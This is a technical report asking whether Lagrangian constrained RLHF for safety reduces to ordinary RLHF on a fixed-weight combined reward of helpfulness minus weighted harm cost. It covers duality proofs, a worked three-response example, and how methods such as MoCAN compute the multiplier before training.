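# Does Lagrangian constrained RLHF reduce to a fixed-weight combined reward?

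## The two training objectives being compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers train a second model to score responses roughly as people would, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Constrained RLHF, a variant meant for safety, uses two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. It trains the language model to get as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a set limit. Most implementations do this with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that the algorithm raises or lowers during training. A simpler method subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and runs ordinary RLHF on the result.

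If the limit applies to average cost, and at least one policy can get strictly under it, then there is a fixed weight on cost for which ordinary RLHF has the same best policy as the constrained problem. Researchers do not seriously dispute this, but they disagree about how to find that weight, whether a real training run gets near the optimum, what a developer gains by stating a limit rather than a weight, and whether average cost is the right quantity to limit.

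### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model with reinforcement learning, sampling its responses and scoring them with the reward model. RLHF is now only one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

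The preferences come as comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early and influential case, InstructGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, with one response preferred in each pair.

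To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a person preferring one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and developers fit it by making the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted choices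 unchanged. This hardly matters for a reward, but it will matter for a cost, because a limit of zero means little on a scale whose zero is arbitrary.

The last step treats the language model as a policy π, which gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training starts from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model. Maximising only the average reward tends to go wrong because the learned reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and enough optimisation will find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses y drawn from π for a prompt x. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability towards responses that π_ref would rarely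 give. The penalty is multiplied by a coefficient β, and the larger β is, the closer the trained policy stays to π_ref and the less the reward affects it.

This recipe doesn't address cases where a helpful answer would also be harmful. The InstructGPT researchers faced this conflict when users asked for something potentially harmful. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those mattered most to the researchers. When each comparison gets a single preference label, labellers have to decide whether to favour helpfulness or harmlessness before training begins.

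### The two problems side by side

Now suppose that a developer has both a reward model r and a cost model c, with higher cost meaning more harm. Write E[·] for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses to them. The constrained problem is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) over policies π, subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d.

The fixed-weight problem is:

maximise E[r(x, y) − w·c(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) over policies π.

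Both objectives use the same prompts, two scoring models, reference policy and β. The only difference is that the developer supplies a threshold d in the constrained problem and a weight w in the fixed-weight problem. Some papers call the fixed-weight version reward shaping.

The Lagrangian connects the two. It moves the constraint into the objective, multiplied by a non-negative number λ, the multiplier:

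L(π, λ) = E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·(E[c] − d).

The constrained problem is equivalent to a game in which one player chooses the policy to maximise L and an opponent then chooses λ to minimise it. If the policy's average cost exceeds d, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by increasing λ. If the average cost is below d, the last term would add to L, so the opponent does best with λ = 0. The first player therefore does best by maximising the original objective while keeping the average cost at or below d.

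The same expression with its terms regrouped reads:

L(π, λ) = E[r − λ·c] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ·d.

For any fixed λ, the final term does not depend on the policy, so the problem reduces to the fixed-weight problem with w = λ. Every Lagrangian method for constrained RLHF therefore optimizes a combined reward r − λ·c at each moment. The remaining question is which values of λ it uses and for how long. We write λ* for the value at which the constrained problem is solved.

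λ is the amount of reward that the developer will give up to remove one unit of cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes λ* as a "shadow price for harmfulness". λ* also measures how much the best achievable objective improves as the limit d is loosened. If λ* is 2, loosening d by 0.1 improves the objective by about 0.2. If ordinary RLHF would have stayed under the limit anyway, λ* is zero.

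In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim of equivalence in this literature, that constrained alignment reduces to an unconstrained problem, but they note that an arbitrary fixed λ need not lead to the constrained optimum. When the limit binds, the best policy for a weight below λ* exceeds the limit, while a weight above λ* lowers average cost further than the developer required and makes the policy less helpful.

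### Where the constrained version came from

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, ICLR 2024) brought the constrained formulation to RLHF from safe reinforcement learning, where an agent has to maximise reward while keeping a measured cost under a bound.

Their initial objective was much stricter than a limit on average cost, since it required c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model might give. They replaced it with a limit on expected cost because guaranteeing the safety of all possible responses is hard with reinforcement learning methods. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) make the same change for the same reason in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. The strict version, read literally, has a further problem. The usual output layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in a different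 context in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Unless something filters the output, every harmful string therefore keeps some tiny chance of appearing, and no amount of training would satisfy the constraint exactly.

The relaxed constraint limits only the average cost, so a model can satisfy it while still giving some harmful responses. Dai and colleagues built their cost model to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. In the sign convention used here, their threshold d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two, so the later rounds required an average cost well below zero. Even then, nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +5 would pass, because their average is −3.1.

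Later work kept this average-cost form, with two adjustments. Dai and colleagues added the KL penalty only in the implementation, whereas Huang and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Chittepu and colleagues include it in the stated objective, so the exact solution depends on it. Huang and colleagues also state the limit relative to the reference policy, requiring average cost to be at least b lower than the reference policy's. The two forms are equivalent when d equals the reference policy's average cost minus b, but the relative form avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero because a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out.

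*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on language models using the constrained objective of Dai and colleagues, which it treats as standard. The algorithm updates the policy using the reward minus the current multiplier times the cost, so it also uses a combined reward, with a weight that changes during training.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) attributes unstable training to the multiplier updates and replaces them with a fixed penalty coefficient. Its objective still differs from r − w·c. It subtracts the coefficient times max(E[c] − d, 0), so the penalty is zero once average cost is within the limit d, whereas a fixed weight w keeps pushing cost down however low it already is. When a problem with a KL penalty is solved exactly, this objective recovers the constrained optimum for any coefficient of at least λ*, while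 w must equal λ* to do so.

### Four meanings of "decoupling"

Dai and colleagues describe their method as decoupling helpfulness from harmlessness. "Decoupling" here covers several design choices, and a developer can adopt some without the others.

*Separate labels* means that annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the model refuses in one response and offers a plan in another. The annotators will mark the plan as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless. If they gave only one overall preference, they would presumably pick the refusal, and the data would not record that it was less helpful.

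*Separate models* means fitting r to the helpfulness judgements and c to the harmlessness judgements, so each response gets two scores. Developers who collect separate labels usually fit separate models, although they could still merge both kinds of label into a single score.

With *a stated threshold*, the developer chooses d and lets the weight follow from it.

Finally, with *an adaptive multiplier*, the weight λ rises during the run when measured average cost is above d and falls when it is below. This is called primal-dual training because the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. One-shot methods, such as that of Huang and colleagues, also start from a threshold, but they compute λ* beforehand and train the policy once with that weight held constant.

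| Approach | Labels | Scores per response | Number the developer sets for safety | Weight on cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on one overall preference | Combined | One | None | None |
| RLHF on r − w·c | Separate | Two | w | Constant |
| One-shot method | Separate | Two | d | Constant, at an estimate of λ* |
| Primal-dual training, as in Safe RLHF | Separate | Two | d | Changes with measured cost |

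The fixed-weight approach already uses separate labels and separate models, because computing r − w·c requires both r and c. An experiment in which Safe RLHF beats RLHF trained on a single overall preference may therefore be good evidence for collecting two kinds of label without being evidence about whether the multiplier needs to adapt.

### Three senses of "reduces to"

The claim that constrained RLHF reduces to a fixed weight is also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues assert it in the mathematical sense that, among all possible ways of assigning probabilities to responses, the optimal policy for the constrained problem is also optimal for r − w·c at the right w.

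A claim about *the result of an actual training run* is stronger. Developers adjust a neural network's parameters by gradient steps instead of searching over all possible policies, and Li and colleagues note that a problem that is well behaved over policies is no longer well behaved over parameters. Updating the policy and the multiplier together can also make them circle around the solution without settling on it. For standard methods of this kind, theory generally guarantees only that the average over the run converges, but developers deploy the final model. So a run with a moving multiplier and a run with the constant λ* may finish with different models even though they share an optimum, and the shared optimum doesn't indicate which model will be better.

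The two objectives also differ in *what the developer has to specify*. Chittepu and colleagues contrast manually tuned penalties with an explicit safety budget, and the two require different knowledge. A developer who chooses w = 2 decides that one unit on the cost model's scale is worth two on the reward model's scale, without knowing how harmful the trained model will be on average. Choosing d = −3 fixes the average harm score but leaves open how much helpfulness must be given up to reach it. Either number determines the other only once the prompts, both scoring models, β and the reference policy are fixed. If the developer retrains the reward model, the old w may correspond to a quite different average cost, while d keeps its meaning as long as the cost model has not changed.

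## The optimal policy and the weight that reproduces it

For any fixed weight on cost, the best policy under a KL penalty has an explicit formula. The formula shows which weight reproduces a given cost limit, and when no weight does.

### The best policy for a fixed weight

Fix a multiplier λ ≥ 0. With the KL divergence written out as an average over the policy's own responses, the Lagrangian is:

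L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y) − β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] + λ·d.

The policy that maximises it takes the reference policy, multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its combined reward, and rescales:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

Here Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to x, so the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the combined reward:

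r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y) = β·log(π_λ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z_λ(x).

Now substitute this into the Lagrangian. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves:

L(π, λ) = β·E_x[log Z_λ(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ) + λ·d,

where E_x is the average over prompts. Only the middle term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. So π_λ maximises the Lagrangian, and no other policy does.

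*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preference pairs without a separate reward model, gives this derivation for a single reward. The argument works for any scoring function, so it also holds with r − λ·c in place of r. It assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses and that Z_λ(x) is finite, which bounded scores guarantee.

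The threshold d does not appear in π_λ. Including it in the reward, so that each response scores r − λ·(c − d), multiplies every numerator and Z_λ(x) by the same factor, exp(λ·d/β), which cancels. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way, as *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves.

Z_λ(x) also cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Training shifts the log-odds between them by (Δr − λ·Δc)/β, where Δr and Δc are the differences in reward and cost. If λ = β and the responses are equally helpful but one is one unit more harmful, training divides the odds of the more harmful response over the other by e, or about 2.7.

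Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the formula also splits into two stages. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran et al., 2024) proves that the constrained optimum is the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce from the reward alone, reweighted by exp(−λ*·c/β). Its method therefore trains for helpfulness first, then uses the resulting policy as the reference when training for harmlessness with KL coefficient β/λ. In theory, the two stages can come in either order.

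### Why one weight reproduces the constrained optimum

Write J(π) for the original objective, E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The largest value of the Lagrangian at a given λ is the dual function, and the derivation above has already supplied it:

D(λ) = β·E_x[log Z_λ(x)] + λ·d.

For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is an upper bound on the J of any permitted policy. If π keeps its average cost at or below d, then −λ·(E[c] − d) is zero or positive, so J(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ D(λ). The lowest bound is D(λ*), and by strong duality it equals the best J among the permitted policies.

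Strong duality holds here under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have average cost at most d − ρ for some ρ > 0. This follows from standard convex optimisation, because any mixture of two policies is a policy, average cost is linear in the probabilities, and J is concave. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes this argument for the Safe RLHF problem with a KL penalty, and *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes it for several constraints at once.

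Slater's condition is usually easy to meet because, as Wachi and colleagues point out, a model that refuses anything doubtful is easy to obtain if it doesn't have to be helpful. When the possible responses and their scores are known, the condition can also be tested exactly, and the algorithm in Latham and Moharrami's *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) includes such a test. In the terms used here, it takes the least harmful response to every prompt and checks whether the average cost of those responses is below d. If it isn't, no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly.

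Now let π* be the solution of the constrained problem. Strong duality gives:

J(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = J(π*) − λ*·(E[c] − d) ≥ J(π*),

with E[c] taken under π*. The inequality on the left holds because D(λ*) is the largest value of the Lagrangian at λ*, and the one on the right because π* respects the limit. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities must be equalities.

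Equality on the right means that λ*·(E[c] − d) = 0, so either the average cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero (complementary slackness). Equality on the left means that π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. Only one policy does that, so π* = π_λ*. The fixed-weight objective with w = λ* differs from the Lagrangian only by the constant λ*·d, so the constrained optimum is also the only optimal policy for ordinary RLHF on r − λ*·c.

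The converse needs weaker assumptions. Suppose a developer picks any weight w and finds the best policy for r − w·c, which has average cost d. This policy also solves the constrained problem with limit d. If another policy had a higher J and no more cost, it would also have a higher J − w·E[c], which the first policy already maximizes. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) proves both directions for reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, and uses Slater's condition only to go from a limit to a weight.

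The KL coefficient is also a Lagrange multiplier. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which studies how well preference-based training serves people's average utility, proves a similar equivalence between penalising the KL divergence and putting a hard limit on it. The result allows an infinite multiplier, because some limits are too tight for any finite multiplier to enforce. The same problem arises when the threshold on cost is set at the lowest achievable value.

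### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The full answer is helpful but harmful, the cautious answer leaves out the dangerous part, and the refusal is useless and safe. In this example, β = 1 and d = 0.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |

With no weight on cost, the three numerators are 0.5·e² ≈ 3.69, 0.3·e ≈ 0.82 and 0.2. They add up to 4.71, so the probabilities are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The average cost is 0.66, well over the limit. The reference policy also exceeds it, with an average cost of 0.15. Slater's condition still holds, since a policy that always refuses has a cost of −1.

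The constraint therefore binds, and λ* is the value at which average cost under π_λ is exactly zero. Multiplying through by Z_λ turns this into one equation in one unknown:

0.5·e^(2 − λ) − 0.5·0.3·e^(1 + λ/2) − 0.2·e^λ = 0.

Its solution is λ* ≈ 1.06, with probabilities of about 0.39, 0.43 and 0.18.

A direct solution of the constrained problem, with no multiplier anywhere, confirms the answer. J is concave and its unconstrained maximum breaks the limit, so the optimum must have an average cost of exactly zero. Let p be the probability of the cautious answer. The zero-cost requirement then forces the full answer to have probability 0.5 − 0.25p and the refusal 0.5 − 0.75p, and average reward comes to 1 + 0.5p. Only p is left to choose. Setting the derivative of J with respect to p to zero gives:

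0.5 + 0.25·log((0.5 − 0.25p)/0.5) + 0.75·log((0.5 − 0.75p)/0.2) = log(p/0.3).

The solution is p ≈ 0.43, which makes the other two probabilities 0.39 and 0.18.

Now suppose a developer who doesn't know the threshold trains on r − 1.06·c. The combined rewards are 0.94 for the full answer, 1.53 for the cautious one and 1.06 for the refusal. The numerators are 1.28, 1.39 and 0.58, and dividing by their sum gives the same probabilities as before, 0.39, 0.43 and 0.18. The match is exact only for the unrounded multiplier, which is nearer 1.0645; a weight of 1.06 leaves an average cost of about 0.003.

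The refusal has a higher combined reward than the full answer but is less than half as likely. The reference policy gives the full answer a probability of 0.5 and the refusal 0.2, and at β = 1 a gap of 0.12 in combined reward offsets little of that difference.

### What the KL penalty contributes

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, assuming only bounded rewards and Slater's condition. The penalty matters because it makes the best policy at λ* unique, which the last step of this report's proof requires.

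The three responses show that when β = 0, maximizing r − λ*·c may not recover the constrained optimum. The constrained optimum is to give the full answer a third of the time and the cautious answer otherwise, for an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 4/3. The multiplier is λ* = 2/3. At that weight, the full answer has a combined reward of 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 and the cautious answer has 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so every mixture of the two is equally good under r − λ*·c. These tied policies include always giving the full answer, which has an average cost of 1 and exceeds the limit, and always giving the cautious answer, which stays within the limit but earns a reward of only 1.

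Changing the weight doesn't help. At a weight slightly below 2/3, the optimal policy always gives the full answer, and slightly above 2/3 it always gives the cautious one. The constrained optimum is always one of the best policies at λ*, but the fixed-weight objective scores all of those policies equally.

Wachi and colleagues warn against solving a constrained problem by fixing λ in advance, a mistake they call the "scalarization fallacy". The warning is fair for problems with ties and for weights chosen without regard to the limit. It doesn't apply to a problem with a KL penalty and w = λ*, as their own theorem shows.

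Latham and Moharrami show that each λ still has exactly one best policy when the KL penalty is replaced by one from a broad family of strictly convex divergences, although the formula for that policy is no longer exponential. The two-stage split of Wachi and colleagues, however, needs the exponential form that KL gives. Some of the alternative penalties also give certain responses a probability of exactly zero, so average cost can stay flat over a range of weights.

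A small β behaves somewhat like β = 0. With β = 0.1 in the example, the multiplier that meets the limit is about 0.75. Using 0.70 instead would give an average cost of about 0.25. At β = 1, an error of the same size would raise average cost by only about 0.03.

### How average cost responds to the weight

The difference in sensitivity follows from an exact formula. Differentiating log π_λ with respect to λ gives:

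∂ log π_λ(y | x)/∂λ = −(c(x, y) − m(x))/β,

where m(x) is the average cost of responses to x under π_λ. Raising the weight thus lowers the probability of responses that are more harmful than the current average for their prompt, and raises the probability of the rest. The effect on the prompt's average cost is the average of c times this derivative, which is −E[(c − m)·c]/β, or minus the variance of c divided by β. Averaging over prompts gives:

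d/dλ E[c] = −E_x[Var(c)]/β,

with both the expectation of c and the variance taken under π_λ, and the variance taken separately within each prompt. The slope of the dual function is d − E[c], so its second derivative is E_x[Var(c)]/β. Latham and Moharrami and Huang and colleagues both derive this result, the latter in the matrix form needed for several constraints.

A variance can't be negative, so average cost never rises with the weight. If responses to at least some prompts differ in cost, it falls strictly. Each binding threshold that some finite weight can reach then has exactly one weight, and sweeping λ upwards from zero traces the whole trade-off between helpfulness and harm. For the three responses with β = 1, the sweep looks like this:

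| λ | Full answer | Cautious answer | Refusal | Average cost | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 | −0.50 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.87 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

As the weight rises, the cautious answer first gains probability from the full answer and later loses it to the refusal. Raising the weight from 1.06 to about 2 would lower average cost to −0.50, further than the limit of zero requires, and would reduce average reward from 1.21 to 0.77.

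Each row is the solution of a constrained problem whose limit is that row's average cost. The last column also shows that the multiplier is the rate at which the best J rises as the limit loosens. Loosening the limit from 0 to 0.38 raises the best J by 0.30, or about 0.79 per unit of cost, which lies between the multipliers at the two ends, 1.06 and 0.5.

The variance formula gives a lower bound on λ*. If costs span a range R within every prompt, their variance is at most R²/4, so average cost falls by at most R²/(4β) per unit of weight. In the example, R = 2 and average cost falls by at most 1 per unit of weight, so removing an excess of 0.66 takes a weight of at least 0.66.

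For an upper bound, Latham and Moharrami use a policy that satisfies the constraint with margin ρ. Call it π̃. Then D(0) ≥ D(λ*) ≥ L(π̃, λ*) ≥ J(π̃) + λ*·ρ, and rearranging gives:

λ* ≤ (D(0) − J(π̃))/ρ.

In the example, the policy that always refuses has a margin of 1. Its J is −1.61, because it earns no reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/0.2). With D(0) = 1.55, the bound is about 3.2, three times the true value.

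### Edge cases

**The limit does not bind.** If RLHF on the reward alone already keeps average cost at or below d, then λ* = 0 and the matching fixed weight is w = 0. The slope of the dual function D at λ = 0 is d minus that average cost, which is zero or positive. Since D is convex, it is therefore smallest at λ = 0. In the example, the limit does not bind when d is about 0.66 or more.

**The limit cannot be met.** If the average cost exceeds d even when every prompt gets its least harmful response, the slope of the dual function D is negative for every λ, so D has no minimum and λ* does not exist. An algorithm that raises λ whenever measured cost exceeds the limit will keep raising it forever. In the example with three responses, this happens for any d below −1.

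When the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, here d = −1, only the policy that always refuses satisfies the constraint. No finite weight reproduces that policy, because π_λ gives the full and cautious answers some probability at every finite λ. Its average cost is −0.87 at λ = 5 and about −0.99 at λ = 10. Slater's condition rules this case out. The lack of a finite weight is also consistent with the upper bound on λ*, which grows without limit as the available margin ρ shrinks to zero.

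If every response to a prompt has the same cost, the weight cannot change the model's behaviour on that prompt, because a term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of π_λ. This holds even if costs differ greatly between prompts. For example, if the cost model recognised dangerous questions but scored every answer to them alike, no weight would make the answers safer. The policy would then meet the cost limit at every weight or at none.

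A mixture of prompts is more likely. Suppose every response to a tenth of the prompts has a cost of 5. Those prompts always add 0.5 to the average cost, so with a limit of zero the other prompts must average about −0.56 or lower. The constraint can still have a solution, but λ* will be higher, and it will affect the model only on prompts where responses differ in cost.

Latham and Moharrami prove that the dual function curves strictly upwards as long as cost varies between responses to the same prompt, for a set of prompts with positive probability. To check for this curvature in practice, Huang and colleagues scored 128 responses from a reproduction of the Alpaca-7B model to each of 1,000 prompts, using the published cost model from Safe RLHF. The scores appeared bounded, and the dual function appeared to curve upwards around its minimum. They tested only one model and one set of prompts,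 but the condition seems unlikely to fail completely with a cost model trained to compare responses to the same prompt.

With several costs c₁, …, c_m and a limit on each, the weight becomes a vector, and the best policy is π_ref reweighted by exp((r − λ₁·c₁ − … − λ_m·c_m)/β). Slater's condition requires a single policy that strictly satisfies all the limits. Complementary slackness applies to each constraint, so those that don't bind get a weight of zero.

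However, the weights can't be tuned one at a time. Raising λ₁ changes the average of c₂ at a rate of −E_x[Cov(c₁, c₂)]/β, where Cov is the covariance across responses to the same prompt. Suppose c₁ measures harm and c₂ measures needless refusal. For many prompts, the less harmful responses will be the refusals, so the covariance is negative, and a higher weight on harm raises the average refusal cost. The weight on refusal then has to go up too, which raises harm again.

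The constrained optimum remains a single policy, but more than one vector of weights may produce it. Huang and colleagues show that the weights are unique as long as no nontrivial linear combination of the costs depends only on the prompt. For example, if two cost models differ only by a constant for each prompt, any split of the same total weight between them gives the same policy.

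## Computing the multiplier before training

A developer who wants to train once on r − λ*·c has to know λ* before training starts. They could find it by training a model with one weight, measuring its average cost and trying again with a higher or lower weight, but each trial takes a full training run. With the formula for π_λ, they can instead estimate the average cost of π_λ at any λ using only responses from the reference policy, which takes much less compute.

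### A convex problem in one variable

Write E_ref for the average over the reference policy's responses to a prompt x. The normalising sum is then Z_λ(x) = E_ref[exp((r − λ·c)/β)], and the dual function becomes:

D(λ) = β·E_x[log E_ref[exp((r(x, y) − λ·(c(x, y) − d))/β)]].

Minimising D requires finding only one number, while solving the constrained problem directly requires finding a probability for every possible response to every prompt. The search is easy because D is convex, as the variance formula showed, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The formula does not involve the trained policy, so a developer needs only responses from the reference policy and their two scores.

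The slope of D at λ is d minus the average cost of π_λ. For a single prompt, that average cost is a weighted average over reference responses:

E_ref[c·exp((r − λ·c)/β)] / E_ref[exp((r − λ·c)/β)].

The average over prompts is the figure to compare with the limit, d. If the average is above d, λ has to go up. If it is below d, λ can come down until λ reaches zero.

In the three-response example with β = 1 and d = 0, the reweighted average cost at λ = 0 is 0.66, so a step of size 1 against the slope raises λ to 0.66. The average cost there is 0.28, which raises λ to 0.94. Three more steps give 1.02, 1.05 and 1.06, close to the exact value of 1.0645. The calculation uses only the reference probabilities and the scores.

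### MoCAN as an algorithm

Huang and colleagues turned this calculation into an algorithm called MoCAN, for developers who already have a reward model and a cost model. It works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to each of a set of prompts from the reference policy, and score them with both models.
2. Pick a trial λ. For each prompt, compute (r − λ·c)/β for every sampled response and apply a softmax, which exponentiates these numbers and divides by their sum so that they become weights adding up to one.
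3. Average the costs for each prompt using those weights, then average over prompts. The result estimates the average cost of π_λ.
4. Move λ against the slope, by a step size times the estimated cost minus d. If λ would become negative, set it to zero. Return to the softmax with the new λ, and stop when λ settles.
5. Train the language model once on r − λ*·c.

The language model generates responses only at the start. The search then does arithmetic on a stored table of scores, which a developer can reuse for other limits and values of β. Huang and colleagues also use the table to estimate the reference policy's average cost, because they set the limit relative to that policy.

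MoCAN trains on synthetic preferences. It takes two responses, y₀ and y₁, to the same prompt x, computes their combined rewards r_λ = r − λ*·c, and labels y₁ as preferred with probability σ(r_λ(x, y₁) − r_λ(x, y₀)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a computed score in place of a human judgement. In the three-response example, the cautious answer would be labelled as preferred to the full answer about 64% of the time. The pairs can come from the reference policy or an existing dataset.

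MoCAN then trains on the labelled pairs with the loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). With y₊ as the preferred response and y₋ as the other, the loss for one pair is:

−log σ(β·log(π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β·log(π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x))).

Averaged over many labels, this loss is lowest when the difference inside σ equals the difference in combined reward. That equality holds for π_λ, so with enough pairs and a flexible enough network, training should arrive at the policy that reinforcement learning on r − λ*·c would produce. Huang and colleagues preferred this method because training on a fixed dataset tends to be more stable than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that many RLHF systems use. A developer could still take λ* from the first part of MoCAN and train with PPO.

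### Predicted and measured cost

The calculation predicts how much average cost should fall at each weight, and a developer can check the prediction by training models at those weights. Huang and colleagues did this with β = 0.1. They reused the Alpaca-7B responses from their check of the dual function's curvature, 128 for each of 1,000 prompts. The published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF supplied the scores. The researchers chose eight limits, computed the multiplier for each, and trained a model at each of the eight weights. They then generated two responses to every test prompt and scored them.

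| Weight λ | Predicted fall in average cost | 95% interval for the trained model | Prediction inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | Yes |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | No |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | No |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | Yes |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | Yes, at its upper end |

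The negative numbers in the top row mean that the cost rose. At a weight of 0.10, the reward dominated and training made the model more harmful.

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the interval. The two misses are small, and in both the trained model was safer than predicted. At the three highest weights, however, the interval's midpoint is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction. Those weights correspond to the strictest limits, where a shortfall matters most. The intervals come from resampling the evaluation data, so they don't include variation between training runs at the same weight.

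The same scoring models supplied the training signal and did this evaluation. The table therefore shows that training changes the cost score by about as much as the calculation predicts, which a developer needs to know to trust the calculated λ*, but it doesn't show that people would find the responses less harmful. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo compare the trained models with the starting model, and it too judged the responses safer and less helpful at higher weights. That supports the direction of the effect but not its size in units of cost.

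Training took about 15 hours per model on a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. Huang and colleagues estimate that Safe RLHF would take 40 to 60 hours, but they extrapolated from another paper's running time on different hardware and from Safe RLHF's larger dataset.

### How many responses the estimate needs

Huang and colleagues recomputed λ* with fewer prompts and with fewer responses per prompt. About 600 prompts were enough for the multiplier to settle when the required reduction in cost was reasonably large. The number of responses mattered more: with fewer than about 100 per prompt, the estimated multiplier was too high, especially for strict limits.

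They explain only that the softmax estimate is biased because it is non-linear, but the direction of the bias can be worked out. A strict limit requires π_λ to favour responses that the reference policy seldom gives. If a small sample contains none of them, reweighting cannot add them, so the estimated cost stays too high and the search raises λ to compensate.

Suppose the limit in the three-response example is −0.8, for which the exact multiplier is about 3.8. A developer has many such prompts but samples only five responses to each. The reference policy refuses 20% of the time, so about a third of the prompts have no refusal among their samples, and their estimated cost can't go below −0.5. Across all prompts, the lowest average estimated cost that any weight can produce is −0.79. This is still above the limit, so the search would keep raising λ forever.

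More generally, with I responses per prompt, the estimated cost exceeds the true cost of π_λ by approximately

−Cov(c, π_λ/π_ref)/I,

where the covariance is over responses that π_λ gives to the prompt. At a high weight, the responses whose probability has grown most are the harmless ones, so the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. At a low weight, if the reward favours harmful responses, the sign can flip and λ can come out too low.

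At β = 0.1, a response that beats another by one unit of combined reward gets e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much weight in the softmax, so most of the weight for a prompt probably falls on a few of the 128 responses. The predictions in the table support this. Between λ = 0.10 and λ = 0.35, the predicted cost falls by about 6 units per unit of weight, and multiplying this rate by β gives the average variance of cost within a prompt, about 0.6. The responses with most of the weight therefore typically differ by less than one unit of cost, while the predicted averages in the table span almost seven.

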